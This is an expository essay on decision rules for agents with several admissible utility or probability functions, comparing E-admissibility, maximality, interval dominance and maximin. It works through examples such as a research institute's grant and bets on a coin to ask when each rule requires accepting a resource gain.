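# Choosing With Several Admissible Utility Functions: Which Decision Rules Favour Gaining Resources?

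## Agents with several admissible utility functions, and what counts as a resource gain

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. In the standard version, the agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and it picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. Given any two options, such an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This property, called completeness, is one of the axioms of the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. They had doubts about it themselves, and *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes their remark that the idealisation is of "very dubious" value. Robert Aumann, who gave the first systematic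 treatment without the axiom in 1962, found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, even as a demand on ideally rational agents.

A single utility function cannot describe an agent with incomplete preferences, but a set of functions often can. An agent with one function has no reason to turn down extra options if it gives up nothing to get them. For an agent with several functions, the extra options may be excellent on one function and poor on another. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such agents, and the rules differ on whether the agent must accept resources that give it more options.

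### Unranked options and the small-improvement test

Suppose someone is choosing between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, and after careful thought finds neither better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than it was, but Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, thinks the improved legal career need not be better than the philosophical one. Chang concludes that the two original careers were not equally good, because if they had been, the extra money would have made the legal career the better of the two.

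The argument predates Chang's name for it, the "Small-Improvement Argument". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce gave a full version for preferences in a 1958 paper, crediting Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later made it familiar to philosophers with the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

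*A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) defines incomparability and indifference for preferences over gambles. Two options are incomparable when the agent strictly prefers neither. Indifference also requires that the agent can swap one option for the other inside any lottery without changing how that lottery compares with anything else. So if an agent is indifferent between A and B, and prefers a slightly better option A+ to A, it must also prefer A+ to B. If it strictly prefers neither A nor B but does not prefer A+ to B, then it is not indifferent between A and B. Its preferences leave the two unranked, and preferences with such gaps are called incomplete.

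A sceptic can reply that one career is better, or that the two are exactly equal, and that the chooser cannot tell which is true. This reply has some force because careers are hard to judge. Chang answers with an example about comparing the taste of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. The drinker knows how both taste and is the authority on which tastes better to her. She may still find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. When the philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the coffee fades by the time one savours the tea, Chang changed the example to two dresses hanging side by side.

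A more abstract version of the argument does not rely on judgements about particular cases. The legal career is better than the philosophy career if its salary is high enough, and worse if its salary is low enough. If adding a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, then at some salary in between the legal career is neither better nor worse. The two careers cannot be exactly equal at that salary, because then fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one.

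This resembles the old puzzle about how many hairs a man needs in order not to be bald, as Chang admits. Some philosophers, including John Broome, think such cases involve only vagueness, so that it is indeterminate which career is better. Chang holds instead that the careers may be "on a par", a fourth relation of comparability besides better, worse and equal. The dispute is unresolved, but it matters less for choice than for the theory of value, because on either view no single ranking of the two careers can be singled out as the agent's own, and the agent still has to choose between them.

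Incomplete preferences also differ from uncertainty about one's own goals, though the same mathematics can describe both. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2013), in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, list several reasons for assigning a person more than one utility function: incomplete preferences, doubt about one's tastes, or a mind made up of several "selves". *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets the functions as tastes the agent may turn out to have in future. Sometimes only an observer's knowledge is incomplete. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, give the example of a company that infers its customers' preferences from surveys and a few observed purchases. The customers may have complete preferences that the company lacks the data to identify.

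Suppose an agent is unsure which of two utility functions is its real one. If it thinks they are equally likely and can measure both on a common scale, it can rank its options by the average of the two. It also has a reason to investigate which function is the right one. An agent with incomplete preferences has no real utility function to discover among the candidates, and no probabilities to weight them by.

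### Representing the gaps by a set

The person in the career example might have two utility functions, one that puts more weight on income and one that puts more weight on intellectual freedom. Suppose law is worth 7 on the first function and 3 on the second, written (7, 3), and philosophy is worth (4, 6). The first function ranks law higher and the second ranks philosophy higher, so the careers are unranked. A raise that lifts law to (7.1, 3.1) improves it on both functions, but the second still ranks philosophy higher, so the careers remain unranked. If each function had valued the two careers equally before the raise, the raise would have ranked law above philosophy.

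The general principle is unanimity. For a set U of utility functions,

x is at least as good as y for the agent if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

When U has one member, this is ordinary expected utility theory. When it has more, some pairs will usually be unranked. The functions need not be assumed at the start. As Danan and colleagues report, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed in 2004 which conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries guarantee that some set of utility functions represents them by this formula. The conditions are the usual ones without completeness. The central one is independence: if the agent ranks x above y, it also ranks a 30% chance of x above a 30% chance of y when the remaining 70% brings the same thing in both cases. McCarthy and colleagues point out that this would be unreasonable for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar, but it is plausible for mixtures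 of chances. A continuity condition also rules out sudden jumps in preference when probabilities change slightly. McCarthy and colleagues show that independence and a standard form of continuity are enough when the space of options has countable dimension but can be insufficient in larger spaces, a difficulty that does not arise with a finite list of outcomes.

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. If two functions rank x at least as high as y, so does any weighted average of them, and adding these averages to the set leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Under some choice rules, however, adding them can affect what the agent chooses.

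An agent may also lack a definite probability for some events, such as a war or a drought in the next decade, and a set of probability functions can then represent its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* entry compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion and together make up the agent's state of belief. Here too, the agent prefers one act to another when every member does. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) describe a policymaker who knows her goals and lacks only the probabilities. They observe that when there is too little evidence, saying nothing can seem more rational than pretending to know. The philosopher Isaac Levi made a similar point in 1985, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.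 He wrote that declining to name a probability may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not support one.

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls the two conditions "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes". An agent can have both, and Seidenfeld and colleagues treat that case. They start from a strict preference that is transitive and satisfies independence and a continuity condition, then add two axioms that limit how much the value of a prize can depend on the circumstances in which the agent receives it. They represent the agent's preferences by a set of pairs, each with one probability function and one utility function.

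When two people differ in both their beliefs and their values but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prizes, no compromise between them respects every strict preference they share. Seidenfeld and colleagues cite their own 1989 theorem for this result, which shows that the only pairs of a probability and a utility function that respect those preferences are the two people's own. A set of such pairs may therefore have to stay in separate pieces, whereas a set of utility functions alone can always include the averages of its members.

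They also describe an agent whose preferences are about as incomplete as they could be. It ranks a middling prize above the worst prize and below the best one. Every utility function in its set assigns 0 to the worst prize and 1 to the best, and for each number strictly between 0 and 1, some function assigns that value to the middling prize. The agent has no preference between the middling prize and a gamble with a 1% chance of the best prize and a 99% chance of the worst. Raising the chance of the best prize from 1% to 99% still doesn't make it prefer the gamble, because some function in the set values the middling prize at 0.995, above the gamble's expected utility of 0.99.

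From here on, the admissible set means the utility functions, or the pairs of probability and utility, that jointly represent one agent, with none privileged over the others. The set determines which options the agent can rank, but not how it should choose between options it cannot rank. Gilboa and colleagues give the standard argument for completeness, which is that the agent will eventually decide, and a theory that provides only a well-reasoned but partial ranking may have little to do with that decision. The agent therefore needs a choice rule for options the set leaves unranked.

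### Menus and gains

An act often matters mainly for what it lets the agent do next. The menu of an act is the set of options the agent will have after it. A free gain is an act that keeps every option on the old menu, makes none of them worse, and adds at least one new option. An unconditional gift of money comes close if the recipient can simply leave it unused. A costly gain also adds options but makes some old outcome worse or removes it, as when a loan brings interest payments or taking a new post means giving up the old one. Gains are usually costly. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formally treats gains of this general sort as gains in power and grants that most if not all real choices involve trade-offs.

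For an agent with one utility function u, declining a free gain is never better than accepting it. Let M be the menu after declining and M′ the menu after accepting, so that M′ contains everything in M. The agent will later take whichever available option u ranks highest. The best option in M is still there in M′, and therefore

max u over M′ ≥ max u over M.

Accepting is strictly better if some new option beats every old one; otherwise, accepting and declining tie. The argument assumes that the agent expects to keep the same utility function and to go on choosing by it, and that accepting does not make the old options worse. If accepting lowers the value of the best old option from 2 to 1.9 and the new options are worth only 1, the agent does better to decline.

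A free gain can thus be worth nothing to a given agent, as a free ski pass is to someone who would never ski. An all-round gain raises the highest expected utility the agent can achieve under every utility function, except one that is indifferent between all outcomes. For example, suppose an agent faces an equal chance of each of three outcomes, then gains the option of raising any one of them to 40%, with 30% for each of the others. This is an all-round gain because the agent can make its favourite outcome more likely, whichever that is. But if the old menu already offered one of the three outcomes for certain, no addition could be an all-round gain, because the agent could not improve on that outcome under a utility function that ranks it highest.

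### The grant case

A research institute is partway through a survey when a foundation offers it an unconditional grant. If the institute accepts, it can finish the survey as planned (k), or use the money to switch to a clinical trial (a) or a project in basic theory (b). The institute has two admissible utility functions, u₁, which favours practical benefit, and u₂, which favours understanding. With the value on u₁ listed first, the options are k = (2, 2), a = (4, 1) and b = (1, 4).

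The institute has four plans:

| Plan | Outcome | Value on u₁ | Value on u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | k | 2 | 2 |
| Accept, then take k | k | 2 | 2 |
| Accept, then take a | a | 4 | 1 |
| Accept, then take b | b | 1 | 4 |

Accepting is a free gain, since k stays available and unchanged. It is not an all-round gain, because it would not raise the best available value on a utility function that ranks k highest. Neither of the institute's functions ranks k highest, and accepting is better on each taken separately, since the best available value rises from 2 to 4 on both u₁ and u₂.

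The functions u₁ and u₂ reach 4 at different outcomes, and the institute can carry out only one plan. Moving from k to a gains 2 on u₁ and loses 1 on u₂, and moving from k to b does the reverse. Unanimity therefore leaves k, a and b unranked against one another. A small improvement would not change that, because a trial worth (4.1, 1.1) is better than a but still unranked against k. The four plans also leave out choosing at random, which matters because a fair coin toss between a and b would have an expected value of 2.5 on each function, more than k has on either.

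The same numbers can come from unsettled beliefs. An agent might have one utility function and two admissible probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, that the coming year will be wet. Outcome k is worth 2 in any weather. Option a is worth 5 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, and option b is worth 0 in a wet year and 5 in a dry one. The expected value of a is 4 under the first probability and 1 under the second, and the expected value of b is 1 under the first and 4 under the second. A decision rule can therefore treat this agent's two probabilities the same way it treats the institute's two utility functions.

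A choice rule takes the admissible set and the plans and returns the plans the agent may follow. Accepting the grant is required if every plan the rule allows begins with accepting, permitted if at least one does, and forbidden if none does. If u₁ were the institute's only utility function, the institute would have to accept, because the one best plan is to accept and take a. If its only function ranked k highest, it could accept or decline, because declining leads to the same result as accepting and then finishing the survey. When u₁ and u₂ are both admissible, the rules differ on whether the institute may decline and on what it may do with the money if it accepts.

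## E-admissibility: choose what is best on at least one admissible function

Isaac Levi proposed one rule for an agent like the institute in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) and developed it in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). Under this rule, an agent may choose an option if at least one function in its admissible set ranks that option best, or joint best, among those available. Levi called such options E-admissible, where E stands for expectation.

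### Levi's argument

Levi (1982), in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, considers an agent in suspense between several probability functions. Because the agent has not ruled out using any of them, an option meets the standard of maximising expected utility if and only if it is best on at least one.

Levi denies that the functions in the set are true or false, or that one can be more reliable than another, so the agent can only keep a function or drop it. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, says that an agent should not judge an option fit for choice when it is best on none of the functions the agent has kept, just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling out the possibility that it is true.

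In the book *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) applies this reasoning to conflicting values. Moral principles, professional obligations and personal projects all limit how someone may rank the available options, but seldom to a single ranking. For example, in the chapter *Value Structures*, Jones owes Smith money and believes in repaying debts. Jones must rank paying in cash and paying by check above not paying, but the obligation doesn't determine how cash compares with check. Sometimes two commitments demand incompatible rankings. In the chapter *Uncertainty as a Source of Conflict*, Levi advises suspending judgement between them and evaluating the options with a set of rankings that reflects the conflict. The agent should then choose an option that is best on at least one ranking in the set. It need not resolve the conflict first or believe that the chosen option is better than the alternatives.

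### The rule and the security step

For a menu M and an admissible set U, the rule allows

E(M) = {x in M : for some u in U, u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in M}.

If each member of U is a pair of a probability and a utility function, u(x) is the expected utility of x on that pair. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) expresses the same rule as a union, in which the best options are found separately for each member of the set and then pooled.

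For x to be E-admissible, a single admissible function must rank it at least as high as every rival. An option can fail this test even if, for each rival, some admissible function favours the option, because the function may differ from rival to rival.

If several options pass, Levi allows a further step. In the 1982 paper he favours choosing the surviving option with the highest security level, which can mean its worst possible payoff or its lowest expected utility. He thinks rationality does not require a particular measure, since the choice depends on what the agent cares about. By 1999 he treats this step as optional and lets agents use some other tie-breaker. But he insists that the E-admissibility test comes first, so a high security level cannot bring back an option that is best on no admissible function.

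The sequence makes a difference in Levi's example of a gambler, Miss Julie, who knows nothing about two tennis players and treats every probability p that player 1 will win as permissible. She has three options:

- d₁: gain 55 if player 1 wins, lose 45 if player 2 wins
- d₂: lose 46 if player 1 wins, gain 54 if player 2 wins
- d₃: refuse both bets and get 0

The expected value of d₁ is 100p − 45, and that of d₂ is 54 − 100p. At p = 0.495 both are worth 4.5, and at any other probability one of them is worth more than that. Refusing both bets (d₃) is therefore never best, even though its worst payoff is 0 and theirs are −45 and −46. Levi's rule removes d₃ and then picks d₁, because its worst payoff is slightly better than that of d₂.

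If the bookmaker offers only d₁, refusing is best whenever p is below 0.45, so both options are E-admissible, and security favours refusing. Miss Julie thus refuses d₁ when it is the only bet on offer and takes it when d₂ is also offered. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who would have her maximise her lowest expected utility in both cases, counted this against Levi. They thought that adding an option she does not take should not change her choice between the other two. Levi replies that the objection would succeed if choosing an option meant judging it the best. On his account, Miss Julie never makes that judgement. Refusing is neither better nor worse than d₁ in terms of expected utility in either situation.

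### A safe option that is never best

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, including Levi, 2003) uses a simpler example to show how the rules differ. An agent chooses among three acts whose payoffs depend on whether an event E occurs. The agent's admissible probabilities for E range from 0.25 to 0.75.

| Act | Payoff if E | Payoff if not E | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
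|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the probability of E is p, A is worth p and B is worth 1 − p. One of them is always worth at least 0.5, so C is never best and E-admissibility forbids it. Maximin, which chooses the option with the highest minimum value across the set, requires C, because C's minimum is 0.4 while A's and B's are 0.25. Maximality excludes an option only if some single other option is better on every member of the set, so it permits all three.

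Schervish and colleagues present these acts as abstract gambles. One could instead interpret C as a modest all-purpose resource, such as a cash reserve that is equally useful whether or not E occurs, and A and B as specialised investments. E-admissibility would then forbid the agent to hold the reserve, while maximin would require it.

The interpretation leaves out a common reason for holding cash, which is that the agent can spend it later. Suppose the agent could wait to learn whether E had occurred, then use the cash to secure a payoff of 0.9 in either case. Holding cash would be worth 0.9 under every admissible probability, while A and B would be worth at most 0.75, so E-admissibility would require the agent to hold cash. Flexibility counts under this rule when it raises the best value the agent can reach, but the rule still excludes an option that is tolerable on every function and best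 on none.

### The grant case under plan choice

Plan choice means judging complete courses of action at the outset, as if the agent could bind its later choices. The institute's best plan on u₁ is to accept the grant and run the trial, and its best plan on u₂ is to accept the grant and take up basic theory. The rule allows only these two plans, and both begin with accepting, so it requires the gain. Once it has accepted, the institute also may not go back to the survey.

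This argument extends to other gains. Under plan choice, accepting a free gain is never forbidden, because the best plan after accepting is at least as good on every admissible function as the best plan without the gain. Accepting is required when the best plan after accepting is strictly better on every function. An all-round gain meets that condition for any agent whose set excludes the function that ranks all outcomes equally, but a gain that is only free may not. For example, if the institute had a third function that ranked the survey highest, declining would tie for best on that function, so accepting the grant would be permitted but not required.

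Which options a gain adds also matters, because two specialised gains that an agent may decline separately can combine into one that it must take. Suppose the foundation would pay only for the trial. The institute may decline, because the survey is then best on u₂, where it is worth 2 and the trial is worth 1. It may also decline a grant that pays only for basic theory, because the survey is then best on u₁. But it must accept a grant that could pay for either.

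Many theorists would find this suspicious. A standard consistency condition, called property γ, requires that an option permitted in each of several menus stay permitted in the combined menu. Levi admits that E-admissibility violates this condition and thinks it should. The condition makes sense for an agent that chooses by a single ranking. The institute can defend declining the trial-only grant because u₂ ranks the survey first, and declining the theory-only grant because u₁ does. But no function in the set ranks the survey first when both projects are available.

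### Adding a cost

Now suppose that accepting has a cost e, which lowers every outcome after acceptance by e on both functions. Suppose too that the admissible set contains all the weighted averages of u₁ and u₂. (Levi requires a set of probabilities to contain its averages; Decadt and colleagues do not.) With weight w on u₁ and 1 − w on u₂, the plans worth considering have these values:

- decline: 2
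- accept, then take a: 4w + (1 − w) − e = 1 + 3w − e
- accept, then take b: w + 4(1 − w) − e = 4 − 3w − e

As w rises, a becomes more valuable and b less. The better of the two is worth least at w = 1/2, where both are worth 2.5 − e. Accepting therefore beats declining on every function in the set if 2.5 − e is more than 2, that is, if e is below 0.5. E-admissibility then requires the institute to accept, even though the gain is no longer free.

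At e = 0.5, declining ties for best at equal weights and so becomes permitted. Accepting also remains permitted until e passes 2, when declining is best even on u₁ and u₂. If the set contained only u₁ and u₂, without their averages, accepting would be required for every e below 2.

When e is just above 0.5, very little of the set supports declining. At e = 0.51, declining is best only for weights between about 0.497 and 0.503, but E-admissibility requires only one supporting function. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) proposes ways to measure how large a region of the set supports an option, including the region's greatest width. Such a measure would show how little of the set supports declining at e = 0.51. Levi could not easily use it to rule out declining, because he holds that no admissible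 probability function counts for more than another, and a wider region need not carry more weight.

Levi's security step makes the change at 0.5 much more abrupt. The security level of a plan is its lowest value across the set of admissible functions, which is 2 for declining and 1 − e for accepting and taking either a or b. While e is below 0.5, declining is not E-admissible, so its higher security level is irrelevant. Once e reaches 0.5, declining becomes E-admissible and the security step selects it. An institute that uses both steps must therefore accept at a cost of 0.49 and decline at a cost of 0.5, and the worst evaluation of its chosen plan rises from 0.51 to 2. An agent that uses E-admissibility alone need not switch, since accepting is permitted at both costs.

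### The excluded compromise

When accepting costs nothing, the survey is a compromise worth 2 on both functions, and no single alternative is better on both. An institute that wanted to avoid doing badly on either of its aims might prefer to finish the survey, but E-admissibility forbids this. Gärdenfors and Sahlin raised this objection with an example like Miss Julie's and called the excluded option "intuitively the best option".

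Levi finds that hard to accept, because Miss Julie would refuse d₃ if she knew the true chance of player 1 winning, whatever that chance was. Likewise, the institute would not finish the survey if it settled on u₁, u₂ or any average of the two. But the objector can answer that a compromise is attractive precisely because the institute has not settled on any of them.

A different reply appeals to randomising. A fair coin toss between the trial and basic theory is worth 2.5 on u₁, u₂ and every average of them, so it beats the survey on every function in the set. Schervish and colleagues prove that if the set is convex (it contains the averages of its members) and closed (it contains its boundary), then every option that E-admissibility excludes is worse, on every member, than some random mixture of the options it allows. The same holds for a convex set without its boundary, provided the menu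 is finite. In the grant case, if acceptance lowers the toss's value by e, to 2.5 − e, the toss stops beating the survey at e = 0.5, which is also where E-admissibility stops excluding the survey.

Without the averages, this reply can fail. If the set contains only u₁ and u₂ and the cost is 1, E-admissibility still requires the institute to accept, because the trial is worth 3 on u₁ and basic theory is worth 3 on u₂. A fair toss between them is now worth only 1.5 on each function, less than the 2 from declining, and no other mixture beats declining on both. The rule also excludes the toss, even when it costs nothing. Jansen and colleagues show that E-admissibility allows a mixture only if some single function ranks every option in it joint best. The function that gives equal weight to u₁ and u₂ ranks the trial and basic theory joint best, but neither u₁ nor u₂ does.

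The reply also assumes that the agent can randomise. Peter Walley, who defended maximality, thought it reasonable to treat mixtures as available, but Levi considers menus that contain every mixture exceptional. If he is right, the coin toss is not enough to justify his rule. If the institute can toss a coin, the survey has no good defence, because maximin and maximality would also reject it in favour of the toss. If it cannot, the toss shows only that a different menu would contain something better. Levi must then rely on the principle that a choice should be best by some admissible standard, which someone who wants to finish the survey will not accept.

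### What pairwise comparisons miss

Levi objects that maximality discards information. In his 1999 example, the agent may assign any probability to a hypothesis and chooses between refusing to bet, for 0, and two opposite bets. Each bet wins 55 or loses 45 in one version, and wins 45 or loses 55 in the other. In both versions, no option is better than another at every probability, so maximality, which compares options in pairs, permits all three. E-admissibility rules out refusing in the first version but permits it in the second. With the better odds, at least one bet has an expected value of 5 or more whatever the probability, so refusing is never best. With the worse odds, both bets have an expected value of −5 when the probability is one half, so refusing is best there.

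Similarly, whether the grant costs 0.2 or 0.8, neither the trial nor basic theory beats declining on both functions, and declining doesn't beat either of them on both. But with the averages in the set, E-admissibility requires the institute to accept at 0.2 and permits it to decline at 0.8. The institute's pairwise rankings of declining, the trial and basic theory therefore don't determine whether it has to accept.

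Adding the coin toss to the menu would reveal the difference, because the toss is better than declining at the lower cost and worse at the higher one. Walley showed that, for closed convex sets, pairwise comparisons exclude the same options as E-admissibility once the menu contains all mixtures. Schervish and colleagues construct a case showing that this does not hold in general.

The case has three states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and three acts:

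| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| f₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | p₁ |
| g | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 2p₁ + p₂ |

The admissible probabilities form a triangle in which p₁ ≤ 1/3 and p₂ ≤ 2p₁, without the part of the edge p₂ = 2p₁ where p₁ ≤ 0.2. Away from that edge, g is worth less than f₁. On the rest of the edge, g ties with f₁, but f₂ is worth more than either. Because g could tie for best only on the missing part, E-admissibility excludes it.

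But no mixture of f₁ and f₂ beats g throughout the set. f₁ alone only ties with g on the remaining part of the edge. A mixture that gives f₂ any chance falls below g close to the missing part, where p₁ is under 0.2. Since nothing beats g everywhere, maximality permits g even when the menu includes every mixture.

Schervish and colleagues then add back one point of the missing edge, the probabilities (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). All three acts are worth 0.2 there, so g ties for best and E-admissibility allows it. The extra point doesn't change any strict preference between two gambles, or which acts maximality allows. Two agents can therefore agree about every pair of gambles, mixtures included, and still differ in what E-admissibility allows them to choose from a menu of three.

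The example depends on a set that contains only part of its boundary, and it would be hard to find a practical reason for an agent to have such a set. The institute's set, made up of u₁, u₂ and all their averages, is closed, so if E-admissibility rules out a plan, some mixture of the allowed plans beats it on every function.

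## Maximality and interval dominance: exclude only what is clearly beaten

Maximality lets the institute choose the survey that E-admissibility forbids, because no single alternative is better under every utility function in the set. Interval dominance is even more permissive, excluding an option only if its highest value across the set is below another option's lowest value.

### Choosing without a best option

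The economist Amartya Sen defended maximality as a general account of reasoned choice. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) pointed out that people often have to choose before they have finished judging the options, so they cannot use a rule that requires a complete ranking. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) argued that the ranking may stay incomplete even after they have finished.

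His argument relies on the distinction between optimal and maximal options. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. If the agent can rank every pair, the optimal and maximal options are the same. If two options are unranked, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

Sen imagines a man called Ashraf who can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After thinking as hard as he can, Ashraf may conclude that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. Sen counts this as finished reasoning, since each comparison has a definite answer. Saving the city would then be "quite acceptable, and yet not obligatory", and so would saving the people. Ashraf can still rank other pairs, and may be sure, for example,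 that losing Nineveh is better than losing the whole of Syria.

Sen argues that Ashraf can act reasonably without ranking the two rescues, by choosing any maximal option. The objection that Ashraf must rank them because he has to act therefore begs the question. Choosing any maximal option is also reasonable when a ranking exists but the agent cannot find it. Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better, should have eaten either one.

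Peter Walley, a statistician, derived the same rule from the prices an agent would pay. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) explains that Walley takes an agent to prefer one gamble to another if it would pay some positive amount to swap the second for the first. It will pay only if the swap has a positive expected value under every probability in its set. In the version of the grant case with one utility function and two probabilities of a wet year, swapping k for a gains 2 under one probability and loses 1 under the other, so the agent will not pay to swap in either direction. A rule that excluded k or a would add a preference the agent does not have.

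### The two rules

For a menu M and an admissible set U, maximality allows

Max(M) = {x in M : no y in M has u(y) > u(x) for every u in U}.

Interval dominance allows

ID(M) = {x in M : for every y in M, the highest value of x across U ≥ the lowest value of y across U}.

Bradley (2015) notes in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* that maximality and E-admissibility differ mainly in the order of "some" and "every". Under maximality, the function on which x is at least as good may differ from rival to rival, whereas E-admissibility requires one function for all rivals.

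Interval dominance compares the value of x on one function with the value of y on another, which makes sense only if the functions share a scale. It can also permit an option that is worse than another on every function. Suppose the institute can run the trial, worth (4, 1), or run it while wasting some of the money, worth (3.5, 0.5). Maximality excludes the wasteful version because it is worse on both functions. Interval dominance permits it because its highest value, 3.5, is above the other version's lowest value, 1.

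"Interval dominance" has also referred to a much stricter rule, which Bradley traces to the philosopher Henry Kyburg. That rule allows an option only if its lowest value is at least as high as the highest value of every other option. In the grant case, it allows none of the options.

### Rivals that tie on some functions

Bradley describes a coin whose probability p of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. A second bet pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all land heads. The first is worth p and the second p¹⁰, so the first is better unless p is 0 or 1, where the two tie. Because of those ties, the formula above permits the second bet.

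Bradley prefers a version of maximality that also excludes an option if some rival is no worse on any function and better on at least one. This never-worse version excludes the second bet. The formula above is the better-everywhere version.

The difference matters when a gain raises value on only some of the utility functions. Suppose the foundation offers the institute equipment that would allow an improved survey, worth (3, 2), and the institute could still run the original one, worth (2, 2). This free gain raises the best available value on u₁ and leaves it unchanged on u₂. The never-worse version requires the institute to accept, but the better-everywhere version permits it to decline because the improved survey only ties with the original on u₂.

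However, the never-worse version requires accepting a free gain only if a single new plan matches or beats the old one on every function. The original grant raises the best available value on both functions, but the trial is worse than the survey on u₂, and basic theory is worse than the survey on u₁. Both versions therefore permit the institute to decline the grant.

Walley's own definition adds a narrower condition to the better-everywhere version, also excluding any option that pays no more than some rival in any state of the world and pays less in at least one. This excludes the bet on ten heads, which pays only when the bet on one head also pays. But Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, admits that lowest expected values do not fully determine an agent's preferences when there are ties. If the lowest expected value of giving up Y for X is exactly zero,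 the agent finds X at least as good as Y, but may or may not strictly prefer it. Determining whether it does requires more information about the agent's preferences.

From here on, maximality means the better-everywhere version unless the text says otherwise.

### Six bets on a coin

In an example from Troffaes, each of the rules introduced so far gives a different result. An agent knows only that a coin's probability of landing heads is between 0.28 and 0.70, and must choose one of six bets.

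| Bet | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

E-admissibility allows bets 1, 2 and 3. Bet 2 is best when the probability of heads is below 0.4, bet 3 when it is between 0.4 and two thirds, and bet 1 when it is above two thirds.

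Maximality also allows bet 5. This bet is worth 2.35, and the best available bet is always worth at least 2.4, so bet 5 is never best. But no single bet is better than it across the whole range of probabilities. Bet 3 is worth less than 2.35 when the probability of heads is below 0.35, bet 2 when it is above about 0.41, and bet 1 when it is below about 0.59.

Interval dominance also allows bet 6, which maximality excludes because bet 1 is better at every probability in the range, by 0.19 at one end and 0.02 at the other. Interval dominance excludes a bet only if its highest value is below the best of the lowest values, which is the 2.35 that bet 5 pays for certain. Bet 6 has a highest value of 2.78, so it stays. All these rules exclude bet 4, whose highest value is 2.30. Maximin allows only bet 5.

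Troffaes then considers a lottery that gives the agent a 20% chance of bet 2 and an 80% chance of bet 3. Its expected payoff is 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it beats bet 5 at every probability of heads. If the agent can choose this lottery, maximality and interval dominance both exclude bet 5. Troffaes takes the lottery as a reason to doubt that bet 5 was a good choice in the first place.

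### Which rule's choices contain which

The pattern in the example is general. Troffaes proves that, for a closed convex set of probabilities, every E-admissible option is maximal and every maximal option survives interval dominance. Every maximin option is also maximal, though it need not be E-admissible, as bet 5 shows.

The proof takes one step for each claim:

- If x is best on some function, no rival is better than x on that function, so no rival is better on all of them. An E-admissible option is therefore maximal.
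- If the lowest value of y is above the highest value of x, then y is better than x on every function. An option that interval dominance excludes is therefore one that maximality excludes.
- If y is better than x on every function, consider the function on which y has its lowest value. There x is worth even less, so the lowest value of x is below that of y, and maximin does not choose x.

The last step works only if y reaches its lowest value on some function in the set. Schervish and colleagues give an example where the lowest value is not reached. Suppose the probability of an event can be anything above 0.4, up to 0.75. A bet that pays 1 if the event occurs is then always worth more than a sure 0.4. But the greatest lower bound on the bet's value is also 0.4, so maximin treats the two as equal, while maximality excludes the sure payment.

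By the theorem, maximality allows every plan that E-admissibility or maximin allows, so if maximality requires an agent to accept a gain, the other two rules do too. Interval dominance in turn allows every plan that maximality allows, so if interval dominance requires the agent to accept a gain, all four rules do.

When there are only two options, E-admissibility and maximality agree, because each excludes an option only if the other is better on every function. Interval dominance can still differ from them. If the only options are bets 1 and 6, it permits both, while maximality permits only bet 1.

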